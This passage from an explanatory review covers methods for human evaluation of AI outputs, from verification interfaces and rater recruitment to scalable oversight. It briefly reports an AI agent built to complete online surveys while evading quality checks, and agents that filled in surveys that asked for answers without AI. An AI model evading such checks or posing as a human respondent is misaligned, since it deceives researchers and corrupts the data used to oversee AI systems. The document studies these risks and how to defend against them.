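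Participants were poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones, with or without a cue. Across the whole sample, their ratings of the two differed by only 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of a correct answer would be higher than one of a wrong answer about 55% of the time. Participants had little reason to try harder, since they saw one screenshot with nothing to click and no decision to make. A paid rater with access to sources should do better. But the result suggests caution about displaying a model's confidence on any rating page, because a wrong label may influence raters as much as a right one.

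People also disagree about what the labels mean. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took 85% confidence to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was right, or that the answer matched its source by 85%. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so the user didn't need to. Researchers running a rating study can at least define the number in the instructions and pilot the definition like any other part of the question.

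Finer cues may direct attention better. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 professionals who create stories about the climate, including films, journalism and games. They edited scripts with an AI assistant that quoted from research documents. Each spent 20 minutes with ordinary numbered citations and 20 minutes with a version that also underlined quotes in green, yellow or red to show how closely each matched the source. The second version also let them click a quote to open the source at the relevant passage.

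People hovered over citations and underlines an average of 21.4 times with the second version, up from 3.5 with the first. The increase came from the underlines, which only the second version had and which drew 525 of its 555 hovers, so it doesn't show that people checked six times as much. Hovers on the numbered citations fell from 3.5 to about 1.2 per person. People opened somewhat more source documents (2.6 against 1.8), though this could be chance. They rated both versions about equally easy to check, but their trust rose from 4.6 to 5.1 out of 7.

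Xu and colleagues checked all 84 quotes with yellow or red underlines and found that 79 were wrong. They did not report a similar check of the green quotes, so some invented quotes may have been underlined in green. People hovered over red underlines more often than green ones, but the study did not measure whether they kept fewer false quotes in their scripts, which is the result that would matter most to a rater.

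### Passages, full sources and AI explanations

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how well people find errors. Their 162 American participants checked details, such as where a study took place and what it found, that a language model had extracted from three popular articles about threatened animals. The researchers replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones, for example "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most wording with the answer. The third saw only a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

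The table gives the paper's results and adds the hit rate, false-alarm rate, d′ and c, calculated from the paper's averages. The calculation assumes that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong, which makes accuracy minus acceptance equal to (0.6 × hit rate) − 0.3.

| Measure | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
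| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected (hits) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers rejected (false alarms) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Usefulness of the aid, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The differences in overall accuracy could be chance, and all three groups were about equally confident in their judgements. People who read the explanations missed about six in ten of the wrong answers, but made up for this in overall accuracy by accepting nearly every correct one. Researchers who looked only at overall accuracy would have recommended the explanations, because the people who read them were fastest and gave the highest ratings for usefulness.

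Since d′ barely differs between the groups, the explanations seem to have changed people's readiness to reject an answer more than their ability to judge it. If so, stricter instructions could correct a lenient threshold. But although the researchers had prompted the model to justify every answer, it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead. Participants without the article may have caught mainly those errors. When an explanation defended a wrong answer, even a stricter rater had nothing else on the screen to show that it was wrong. A single d′ describes this mixture of cases poorly. People's reasons for deferring to AI advice also matter, and these involve more than the display.

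The passages saved more than a quarter of the time with little or no loss of sensitivity. For simple facts, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. For answers that combined several facts, such as a list of threats to an animal, people with the full article were more accurate than people with AI explanations and slightly, but not significantly, more accurate than people with passages. Three paragraphs may leave out part of what a rater needs.

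A program that selects passages by their similarity to the answer can also miss information the answer left out, though this experiment did not test that. For the patient on lisinopril, a search based on the long answer's text would probably return passages about doses and stretching rather than the leaflet's warning against combining the drug with ibuprofen. To help raters notice omissions, the search should also use the patient's question.

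Showing the evidence on the page also matters, because people rarely look for it. Irons and colleagues discarded data from participants who seemed not to use the supporting information, a criterion that would exclude many people in ordinary use. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every chatbot tested, yet were mostly satisfied with the answers.

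### Interactive views of reasoning

When there is no source to check an answer against, raters have to follow the model's reasoning, which models often write out as a chain of thought, a series of steps in plain text. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interactive displays make the steps easier to check. The researchers randomly assigned 125 students to one of four displays of solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student judged ten solutions and had to name the faulty step in any that seemed wrong.

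Three of the displays put the problem and a short summary on the left and the reasoning on the right, with matching colors for each quantity. One revealed the reasoning a step at a time, another presented it as simple program code, and the third drew it as a diagram that linked each quantity to the next.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
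| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The correct verdicts are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected all ten without reading them would score 90%, higher than any group's average. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about how often students wrongly reject correct solutions. The interactive displays might have made students more inclined to reject solutions without making them better at spotting errors.

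Finding the faulty step is better evidence, since a student guessing among four to seven steps would be right only 14% to 25% of the time. On this measure, all three interactive displays beat plain text, and the diagram's 19-point lead is large. The time differences between individual displays could be due to chance. The statistics also contain an error, because the paper reports the same test result for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is very unlikely for three different outcomes.

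Students were most satisfied with the diagram overall, but they most wanted to use the interactive text for studying. In this experiment, students also performed better with the displays they liked. The experiment did not measure trust, and it can't separate the effects of the diagram, the colors, the summary and the side-by-side layout. For a designer who can build only one of these, colors or a summary are the easiest to try first.

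### Six formats for the same problem

A developer can also ask the model to organise its reasoning differently instead of redesigning the display. In September 2026, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong) compared six reasoning formats, all generated by GPT-5. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, worked on arithmetic, factual or logic problems. The researchers started with 140 problems, kept 27 that the model answered correctly in every format, and then planted one error in some of the solutions.

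Each person saw one problem in all six formats and looked for errors. They used a second problem to rate how much they would rely on each format and how easy it was to understand. At the end, they chose a favorite format.

| Format | Faulty step found | False alarms | Would rely on it, out of 5 | Easy to understand, out of 5 | Overall favorite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3 people |
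| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.0 | 4.1 | 11 people |
| Plain steps with an agreement score | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0 people |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.9 | 3.6 | 13 people |
| Ordered subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.5 | 3.3 | 11 people |
| Reusable template | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.5 | 3.1 | 7 people |

(The agreement score is the share of several attempts at the problem that reached the same answer.)

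Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain steps better. The preference holds if the plan, subproblem and template formats are counted together, since 31 of the 50 people chose one of them. But the most popular format beat plain steps by only two votes. Plain steps also got the highest ratings for reliance and ease, and people chose them most often as the format that made errors easiest to detect. People's opinions therefore matched their performance more closely than the paper's summary suggests.

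The false-alarm rates are too imprecise to rank the formats. Each is based on fewer than 50 judgements, and the percentages for plain steps and subproblems are consistent with 2 false alarms out of 26 and 5 out of 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in finding faulty steps, 95.5% for plain steps against 57.1% for a plan followed by a solution, is harder to attribute to chance. But it may partly reflect which errors each format contained, because the researchers planted errors in the factual problems only for two other formats. The main results include no significance tests and no comparison of times.

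Lim and colleagues seem to have found that structure hurts, and Zhou and colleagues that it helps, but their experiments changed different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and gave readers colors, a summary and controls. Lim and colleagues changed the prompt, so the formats also differed in wording, length and detail. It would be sensible to design a rating page that keeps the model's plain steps and adds the aids around them, and then to test it with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.

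### Many outputs on one screen

Some judgements require looking at more than one output. A developer may want to know whether a model keeps telling the same story, whether a new prompt changed its behavior, or whether an automated judge treats similar answers alike. People usually read the outputs in a plain list, which becomes tiring after a dozen or so and hard to remember after fifty.

Gero and colleagues (2024) argued for displaying tens to hundreds of responses to one prompt. They tried marking exact matches and passages in similar positions, so that a reader could see what the responses had in common without comparing them line by line. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), Reif, Yang and colleagues tried highlighting shared passages in color in an early version of their tool. The colors made repeated text easy to find, but people still had to read every response in full and struggled to see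 the overall pattern in a large set.

Their finished tool, GROVE, draws the responses as one graph. It links the words of each response into a chain, then merges words from different chains if they match or mean nearly the same thing in context. Each response becomes a line that runs from left to right, joining the others where the wording agrees and leaving them where it differs. Words that many responses share appear larger. When the team asked a model to invent historical figures, for example, most of the lines ran through the name Elara.

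Merging responses can create sentences the model never wrote, because a reader may follow the first half of one response into the second half of another. GROVE draws each response as a continuous line to prevent this, and also lists the original texts.

Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list in three online studies. Each participant used both. In the first study, people decided which of two sets of responses was more varied. In the second, they answered questions about a single set of 20 responses, such as which name appeared most often. In the third, they identified differences between two sets of 20, for example by judging which prompt had probably produced a given sentence.

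| Judgement | People compared | Accuracy with graph minus accuracy with list | Time with graph | Preferred display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which set is more varied | 36 | +12 points | 11 seconds less per question (borderline) | Graph, strongly |
| What one set contains | 26 | −6 points | About a minute more (could be chance) | Opinions split |
| How two sets differ | 40 | −10 points | About a minute more (could be chance) | No clear favorite |

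The graph helped participants judge the overall pattern, while the list helped them with details. Participants did not fully notice this difference. In all three studies they thought the graph helped them understand the range of outputs better, although they answered questions about specific outputs more accurately with the list. Eighty percent viewed a combination of the two positively, and combining them seems the right choice here.

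The result has some limitations. Reif and colleagues assumed a set was more varied if it was generated at a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random. The temperatures differed by only 0.1, so this may not always have been true. The comparisons for the first two studies also leave out 11 of 47 and 18 of 44 people, some of whom ran out of time on one display. The graph suits short responses with similar wording. A hundred long answers about back pain, each with its own structure, would share few words in the same order, and their graph would be tangled.

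### Grouping fragments by function

*EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) groups fragments of AI outputs by function, which brings together similar mistakes that a display based on wording would separate. A language model picks out the fragments of each output that matter for a criterion, labels the function of each one and rates it as good or bad. The tool then places fragments with similar functions close together on a map. For example, if a model explains the immune system to a child by comparing cells to tanks in one answer and to soldiers with guns in another, both fragments land in a group for war imagery, and a developer can see how common the problem is.

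Ten people with experience building on language models used the tool on horror stories and advertisements. For comparison, they also used a version that mapped whole outputs and gave each one a single overall score and explanation. In 15 minutes, they listed an average of 3.4 problems with the automated judge's ratings using fragments and 2.3 using overall scores. Fragments helped partly because participants could put similar ones side by side and see whether the judge had rated them consistently.

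The fragments did not help people find more faults in the stories and advertisements themselves. People listed 2.7 faults with fragments and 3.6 with overall scores, a difference that could be due to chance. With fragments, they were more confident that they could fix the faults they found (5.1 out of 7, against 3.0 with overall scores). With overall scores, many distrusted the judge and read the outputs themselves, opening 34 in detail on average, compared with 21 with fragments. Reading whole outputs tended to reveal broad faults, such as weak writing or poor logic, which are harder to fix.

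These counts include everything participants considered a problem, so nobody knows how many were false alarms. The researchers could have planted inconsistent ratings and counted how many of them participants caught. The tool can also miss qualities of the whole text. In a separate test, it flagged sentences about how to stab a balloon as harmful because its analysis didn't account enough for the context. Evaluators still need a plain list, or at least the full text, to judge structure, tone or whether a story works.

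### Transcripts of AI agents

An AI agent that works on a task for hours leaves a transcript of its messages, commands and results, which can run to hundreds of steps. None of the experiments on reasoning displays used such transcripts. Lim and colleagues catalogued 25 methods, including a format that alternates reasoning with actions, but it was not one of the six they tested.

Their results suggest that raters will need help with longer records, because scrolling is unlikely to be enough to find the key step among hundreds. The solutions in that study averaged fewer than four steps, yet participants agreed only weakly on which step led most directly to the answer (alpha between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format). They noticed a change of approach in 45% to 64% of their responses.

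Grouping steps by function might bring together every case in which an agent deleted a file or skipped a test, even if the commands looked different. A merged graph could show where repeated runs of the same task diverge, if the tool first reduced each step to a short label. An AI-written summary would save the most reading, but the experiment by Irons and colleagues suggests that raters may accept the summary and miss what it leaves out. Linking every sentence of the summary to the original steps would let raters check it, although many won't click the links. Before relying on such a viewer, developers can measure how much it hurts raters' accuracy by planting a forbidden action in half of the transcripts, then comparing the hits and false alarms of raters who use the viewer with those of raters who read the plain log.

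## Recruiting, training and supporting raters

Interface design cannot give raters expertise they lack, such as knowledge of pharmacology, so researchers have to recruit people who can make the judgement in question. They also have to keep raters attentive and make sure that the judgements are their own.

### Matching the rater to the claim

If a study claims that patients find an answer clear, patients should rate it. If it claims that the answer is safe, pharmacists or doctors should rate it, since the lay readers studied by Shekar and colleagues trusted doubtful medical answers about as much as doctors' replies. Trained raters suit claims about whether outputs follow a company's policy, because they can be taught the policy. Crowd workers, who take short paid tasks on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), suit questions that any careful reader can answer. Users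 know best what they wanted from an answer, though those who vote may not be typical.

*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) examined what crowd workers can do and how much they cost. On Prolific, 420 workers compared 1,352 pairs of answers, each about 250 words long and based on documents from a search engine. People wrote half of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the other half. Five workers compared each pair on seven questions, such as which answer is easier to follow. Workers were paid about $13.20 an hour, and a judgement cost about 6 cents, or 30 cents for all five.

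| Judgements included | Average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|
| All workers, all pairs | 0.19 |
| Without the least competent quarter of workers | 0.41 |
| Also without the pairs that were hardest to tell apart | 0.48 |
| Hard pairs only, all workers | −0.07 |
| 30 of the hard pairs, three experts | 0.03 |

Gienapp and colleagues consider the corrected judgements reliable, but the rise in agreement from 0.19 to 0.41 is weaker evidence than it seems. The program that scored the workers' competence had no answer key, so it inferred competence from how well each person's choices matched everyone else's. Removing the lowest scorers was therefore almost certain to raise agreement. This is useful if those people were clicking at random. But if seven of ten raters kept preferring long medical answers, while the other three, all pharmacists, preferred short ones with the right warnings,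 the program would probably rate the pharmacists as incompetent.

The experts in this study were three of its authors, and they judged only pairs on which the crowd had no clear majority. Their low agreement suggests that expertise doesn't help much when two answers are nearly equal. It is weak evidence about answers with a factual error, because the researchers left factual correctness out of the seven questions. Checking it would have required comparing each answer closely with its sources, which costs more than 6 cents.

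Whether experts do better than lay raters depends on the task. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) cites a study in which experts and lay people reached similar agreement when they sorted jobs into occupations. Other researchers have closed the gap by asking questions that require less expertise. For example, someone who can't name a fish species can still say which photograph the fish most resembles. In Kocmi and colleagues' translation experiment, specialists caught more of the planted errors than the cheaper raters did, though the two groups also followed different protocols.

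Experts are scarce, so a project may depend on two or three people whose work nobody checks. A sensible division of labor is for crowd workers to judge clarity and experts to judge safety, with at least two experts scoring some of the same answers.

### How experts experience the work

In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a three-person university team for 12 weeks while it built a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. Szymanski worked inside the team and observed it for about 71 hours. The domain experts were teaching consultants at the same university.

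The team first asked the experts to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied, and give a score and a reason for each. This was so tedious that the developers took over the rating. They believed they had learned from the workshops how the experts would judge. A team can test that belief by having developers and experts independently score the same twenty conversations.

Some experts were also unsure what they were supposed to judge. Their task in the workshops was to improve the criteria for an automated judge, but they kept thinking about how the chatbot should behave. One had to keep remembering that "the LLM was evaluating the chatbot, and we were evaluating the criteria". Another wanted to see the criteria beforehand, and a third wanted to edit the wording and immediately see how the judge's scores changed.

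For another task, experts typed advice to a simulated instructor. One could manage only two or three conversations per 15-to-20-minute session before the problems became repetitive. The same expert described giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" while it was trying to take the expert's job. The consultants took part because they were curious, were paid and trusted their university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a company. These views come from a few colleagues at one institution, but the concern is reasonable anywhere. A consent form should state whether a developer will use the ratings to train a model, and who will own that model.

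### From screening to recalibration

To find raters who can judge whether answers about medicines are safe, researchers might start by screening applicants. Gienapp and colleagues accepted only native English speakers who had completed at least 500 tasks and had an approval rate above 99%. Such filters remove many careless workers, but they also select people who rate for a living and may not resemble ordinary users. Applicants may also lie. Beck describes a study in which about twice as many people said they had an autistic child when the task required it. Researchers should therefore ask about qualifications before revealing which ones they need. They can also test applicants' knowledge, for instance by asking what is missing from the long answer about ibuprofen, although applicants working at home could ask a chatbot.

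According to Beck, written guidelines improve the quality of ratings, but their wording can introduce bias. Examples are especially influential. If every example of an unsafe answer is short, raters may learn that short answers are unsafe.

In a practice session, raters judge a few answers and then see the intended verdict and the reason for it. This catches misunderstandings like the one in the teaching workshops. The feedback can also train raters to guess what the researchers think, so it should cover only cases that the rubric settles. If the study wants raters' own opinions, the practice should teach them how to use the page without showing them intended verdicts.

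The full group of raters then repeats the pilot in a calibration round. Everyone scores the same new answers alone before the group discusses them, and the disagreements show which lines of the rubric still need work. Agreement will rise after the discussion even if everyone has just adopted the most senior pharmacist's opinion, so researchers should measure agreement on fresh answers and keep the original scores.

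During live rating, a minimum completion time can catch people who finished too quickly to have read the texts. Gienapp and colleagues rejected anyone who finished 15 pairs in under 10 minutes (20 seconds per answer). Hidden check items, which look like the rest but have a known verdict, catch people who stay on the page without paying attention.

Check items can also easily remove good raters. Suppose a careful rater fails one check item in ten, through a slip or a reasonable difference of opinion. The table shows the results of three rules when every item has two options.

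| Rule | Careful raters removed | Random clickers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all 5 items | 41% | 3% |
| Pass at least 4 of 5 | 8% | 19% |
| Pass at least 8 of 10 | 7% | 5% |

Using more check items and forgiving a couple of failures works best here, but this assumes that the failures are accidental. Suppose researchers use a joke about a religion, which they have marked as harmless, as a check item. Raters who belong to that religion may consistently disagree, and the rule will remove them. The remaining raters will then agree with each other more because the people with the most relevant objection are gone. A safer check item is one whose verdict no careful person would dispute, such as a response that answers a completely different question from the one asked. Researchers also need to replace the items regularly, since Beck notes that crowd workers exchange strategies in online forums.

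For periodic recalibration, raters rescore some earlier answers. If most of them have become more lenient, the researchers can review the rubric with them and decide which scores to collect again. But raters may remember their earlier scores, which makes them look more consistent than they are. They may also have changed their minds for a good reason, such as learning about a side effect, in which case the old standard needs correcting.

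### Fatigue, pay and distress

Raters' judgments can shift during a session without raters disagreeing more. Beck and colleagues found in hate speech experiments that raters became slightly less likely to label a tweet hateful or offensive as the task went on. Raters also judged a tweet less hateful when it followed a more hateful one. Gienapp and colleagues found almost the same agreement in the first and second halves of a 25-minute session (0.19 and 0.20).

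These results are compatible because if all raters slowly become more reluctant to flag a tweet, their criterion shifts but their agreement can stay the same. Researchers should compare how often people flag items early and late in a session, as well as how well they agree. A suitable session length depends on the work. The crowd workers coped with 25 minutes of comparing short answers, while the teaching consultant was tired of writing after 15 or 20.

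Higher pay attracts more raters, but most of the studies Beck reviews did not find that it improves their work. Very low pay may still make the work worse, because crowd workers in one forum thought it more acceptable to rush through a badly paid task. Raters have a reason to rush if they are paid by the item and to work slowly if they are paid by the hour. Bonuses for good work improved quality in one study and made no clear difference in three others. They are also hard to award fairly when no one knows the correct answers. A bonus for matching the majority would give the pharmacists a reason to stop mentioning the warning. Telling raters what their work is for is cheaper. In one experiment, workers who learned that their labels would help medical research did more and better work than those who were told nothing or were told that the researchers would throw the labels away.

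Rating outputs for safety can also harm raters. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labeling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI. One told the magazine of recurring visions after reading a graphic passage. A news report can't show how common such harm is, but it justifies precautions. Researchers can describe the material before people accept the task, limit how much of it each person sees, offer counseling, and let people skip items or leave without losing pay.

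Skipping can bias the ratings, and researchers should accept and record this. If the people whom a text hurts most are the ones who skip it, the remaining ratings will make it look milder. Repeated exposure may also dull raters' reactions, which could help explain the decline in hate labels, as could tiredness and practice.

### Who is in the pool

Safety ratings depend on who gives them. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another would call an answer unsafe. If 80 of 100 raters come from the first group, they would call the answer unsafe by 54 votes to 46. If only 20 do, they would call it safe by 64 votes to 36.

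Labels can differ with raters' backgrounds. Among American residents in a study by Beck and colleagues, people whose first language was not English labelled significantly fewer tweets as hateful, perhaps because they missed slang or sarcasm. Crowd workers often rate text in a second language. In one project, 48% of the people who labelled English tweets for hate speech lived in Venezuela. Beck also cites research in which conservative raters were more likely than other raters to mark African American English as toxic, and less likely to mark racist language as toxic. Studies of gender have found clear differences in some tasks and none in others.

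Differences between raters can carry over into a model trained on their labels. In one study, a model trained on native English speakers' labels detected more personal attacks than a model trained on non-native speakers' labels. Instructions can reduce rater bias. In another experiment, raters called fewer texts toxic after researchers told them to consider the writer's dialect and likely background.

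Most datasets keep only the majority verdict, which hides such effects. DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, keeps the individual verdicts of more than 100 people on each of 350 chatbot conversations, along with each person's gender, age group and ethnicity. Researchers can use records like these to see which groups object to a conversation and to recalculate the result for a different population. In the example above, a population split evenly between the groups would call the answer unsafe 45% of the time.

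Reweighting requires enough raters in every group, and it can't recover a view that nobody in the pool holds. It also isn't always appropriate, since a demographically balanced pool can't judge whether a drug dose is right if nobody in it knows the answer.

### Raters who secretly use AI

A crowd worker can paste a task into a chatbot and submit the reply. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that MTurk workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries in a small sample of 46. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimated in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* that the share on Prolific was about a third. Both studies asked people to summarize medical abstracts, a slow task that a chatbot can do easily.

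More recent results differ greatly between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. It flagged anyone who admitted using AI, who copied survey text and pasted in other text of at least ten words, or who pasted as many times as there were open-ended questions. These criteria flagged 8% of the Prolific group and 84% of the MTurk group. The study had no independent proof of who had used a chatbot, but misclassification is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

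Some raters may be fully automated. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that could complete surveys and evade quality checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that showing such an agent is possible does not show that many are in use. An agent also has to get an account on a platform and keep it. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, detected automated responses in 11% to 16% of cases on MTurk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. Most of these appeared to come from conventional scripts rather than AI agents. Differences in quality between the platforms' human respondents mattered several times more than automated responses did.

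Prolific funded that study and built its detector, and two *Reply to Westwood* authors have or had ties to the company. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector made no mistakes on 249 test surveys, but Westwood objects that outsiders can't test it. The low figures are plausible but may not last. The preprint's lead author, Andrew Gordon of Prolific, told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

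### What works against hidden AI use

Some common warning signs of AI use are unreliable. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 28 counted unusually fast work as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's study, the suspected AI users took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the others. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't support using a time limit to catch AI users.

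Asking people not to use AI is easy and may help a little. In the 2023 Prolific experiment, a direct request combined with showing the text as an image cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected use on Prolific fell from four people to none with a request, but this could be chance. Asking people afterwards whether they used AI is less useful. In 2023, only 11 of the 31 workers with the strongest evidence against them admitted it, and none of the 150 Prolific participants in the 2025 study did.

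Blocking copy and paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on MTurk, at least 27% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Blocking also removes the best evidence of AI use, so Xu and Malkin recommend allowing pasting and recording it. They also found simple open questions helpful for spotting AI use. Asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle". An answer like "sphere" is a reason to check a participant's other answers, but not to withhold their pay, since plenty of people know the word and could use it without AI.

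In February 2026, Xu and Malkin also gave their survey to three commercial AI agents. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Gemini and Claude refused every time, while Perplexity completed 7 of 30 attempts. Later agents may behave differently, and someone determined to cheat can choose one that doesn't refuse. Checking people's identity or supervising them is probably safer. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, rates such settings as lower risk and warns that nobody has independently tested the platforms' countermeasures against people trying to defeat them.

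Nearly all of this evidence comes from written answers. A rater who shows two outputs to a chatbot and then clicks "A is better" pastes nothing into the page. This can still do serious damage, especially when researchers use the ratings to check an automated judge. Suppose the judge matches unaided raters on 70% of items. If 30% of the raters secretly copy the verdicts of the model used as the judge, the match rises to 79%, and the judge looks better than it is. AI help that researchers provide openly also has problems, but they know which ratings it affected.

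Researchers can record when raters copy the outputs, and ask for a written reason on some items. For an important study, they can also have a random sample of raters work under supervision, in an office or on a video call. If the automated judge agrees much better with the unsupervised raters than with the supervised ones, hidden AI use is a likely explanation.

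## When an AI system helps the rater

Researchers also give raters AI help openly, usually because an output takes more knowledge or time to check than the raters have. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors reviewed short pieces of code in which other contractors had hidden bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review, yet they caught far fewer of the bugs than a language model did. The search for ways to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors is known as scalable oversight.

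For the two answers about ibuprofen, an AI system could help the rater in several ways. It might suggest a label, such as "B is safer", for the rater to confirm, or write a critique noting that A never mentions lisinopril. It might also list research questions, such as whether ibuprofen interacts with blood-pressure drugs, or make the best case for each answer in a pair of opposing arguments. The rater can confirm a suggested label with one click but has to do all the checking to answer a research question.

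### Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias

Anchoring is the tendency of judgements to shift towards a value or suggestion seen earlier. If a slider starts at 80, a rater who would otherwise have given an answer 50 points may give it 65, even with no reason to think the 80 means anything.

A rater with automation bias accepts a suggestion because a machine produced it, and gives too little weight to evidence against it. Such a rater might accept the label "A is safe" even with the drug's leaflet open at the warning about ibuprofen, assuming that the system must have taken the warning into account.

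Once people have formed a belief, confirmation bias affects what they look for and how they interpret what they find. A rater who leans towards response A might look up the usual dose of ibuprofen, find that A has it right, and become surer that A is safe. This can happen just as easily when the belief came from a colleague or the rater's own first impression as when it came from an AI system.

Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias call for different remedies. Leaving the slider blank removes an anchor, warning raters about the system's mistakes may reduce automation bias, and asking them to look for reasons why an answer is wrong counters confirmation bias. Researchers could also distinguish between the three by attributing the same suggestion to an AI system, a colleague or a random draw. Most studies of AI help measure only how often people end up agreeing with the system, which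 any of the three could explain. Agreement can also be sensible, as when a rater who knows nothing about a subject accepts every answer from a system they have heard is right three times out of four.

### Answering questions with a chatbot's help

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported an influential early success in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They chose tasks on which their model, now far outdated, did at least as well as ordinary people but worse than experts, so that they could check the results against known answers. One task was 100 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection. The other was 100 questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left too little time to read the story. Participants could ask the model whatever they liked.

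| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |

People using the model scored much higher than the model alone or people alone. But the results for each task come from only four people, because the team excluded a fifth participant who had outscored the model without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model, which raters in real projects usually can't do. On the exam questions, the model's help raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, a larger increase than in their accuracy.

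Participants credited their success partly to cross-examining the model, for example by asking it about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and came to doubt that this helped. On the exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

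A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. Suppose people alone know a share k of the answers and guess the rest from four options. Their 57.2% then implies

k + 0.25(1 − k) = 0.572, so k = 0.43.

If they keep those answers and copy the model on the other 57% of questions, where it is right 57.2% of the time, they score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76.

That is almost exactly the 75.4% that people achieved with the model, without any cross-examination. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes the model does equally well on questions people know and questions they don't. The number of messages is also weak evidence by itself, since people probably talk longer about harder questions and get more of them wrong anyway.

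Still, the calculation shows why this kind of success may not last. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same people would be right about 97% of the time, only two percentage points more than the model alone. They would not improve on the model's accuracy at all if its answers already reflected everything they knew.

Deferring this way can't explain the gain on the story questions, because people had no prior knowledge of the stories. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on these questions. Participants said they asked the model for quotations and then searched the story for them. Help that leads raters to evidence they can check seems more likely to stay useful as models improve.

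### Researching an answer the AI has already given

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants knew little about the subjects but had time to look things up. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each judged 48 questions over several weeks. The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

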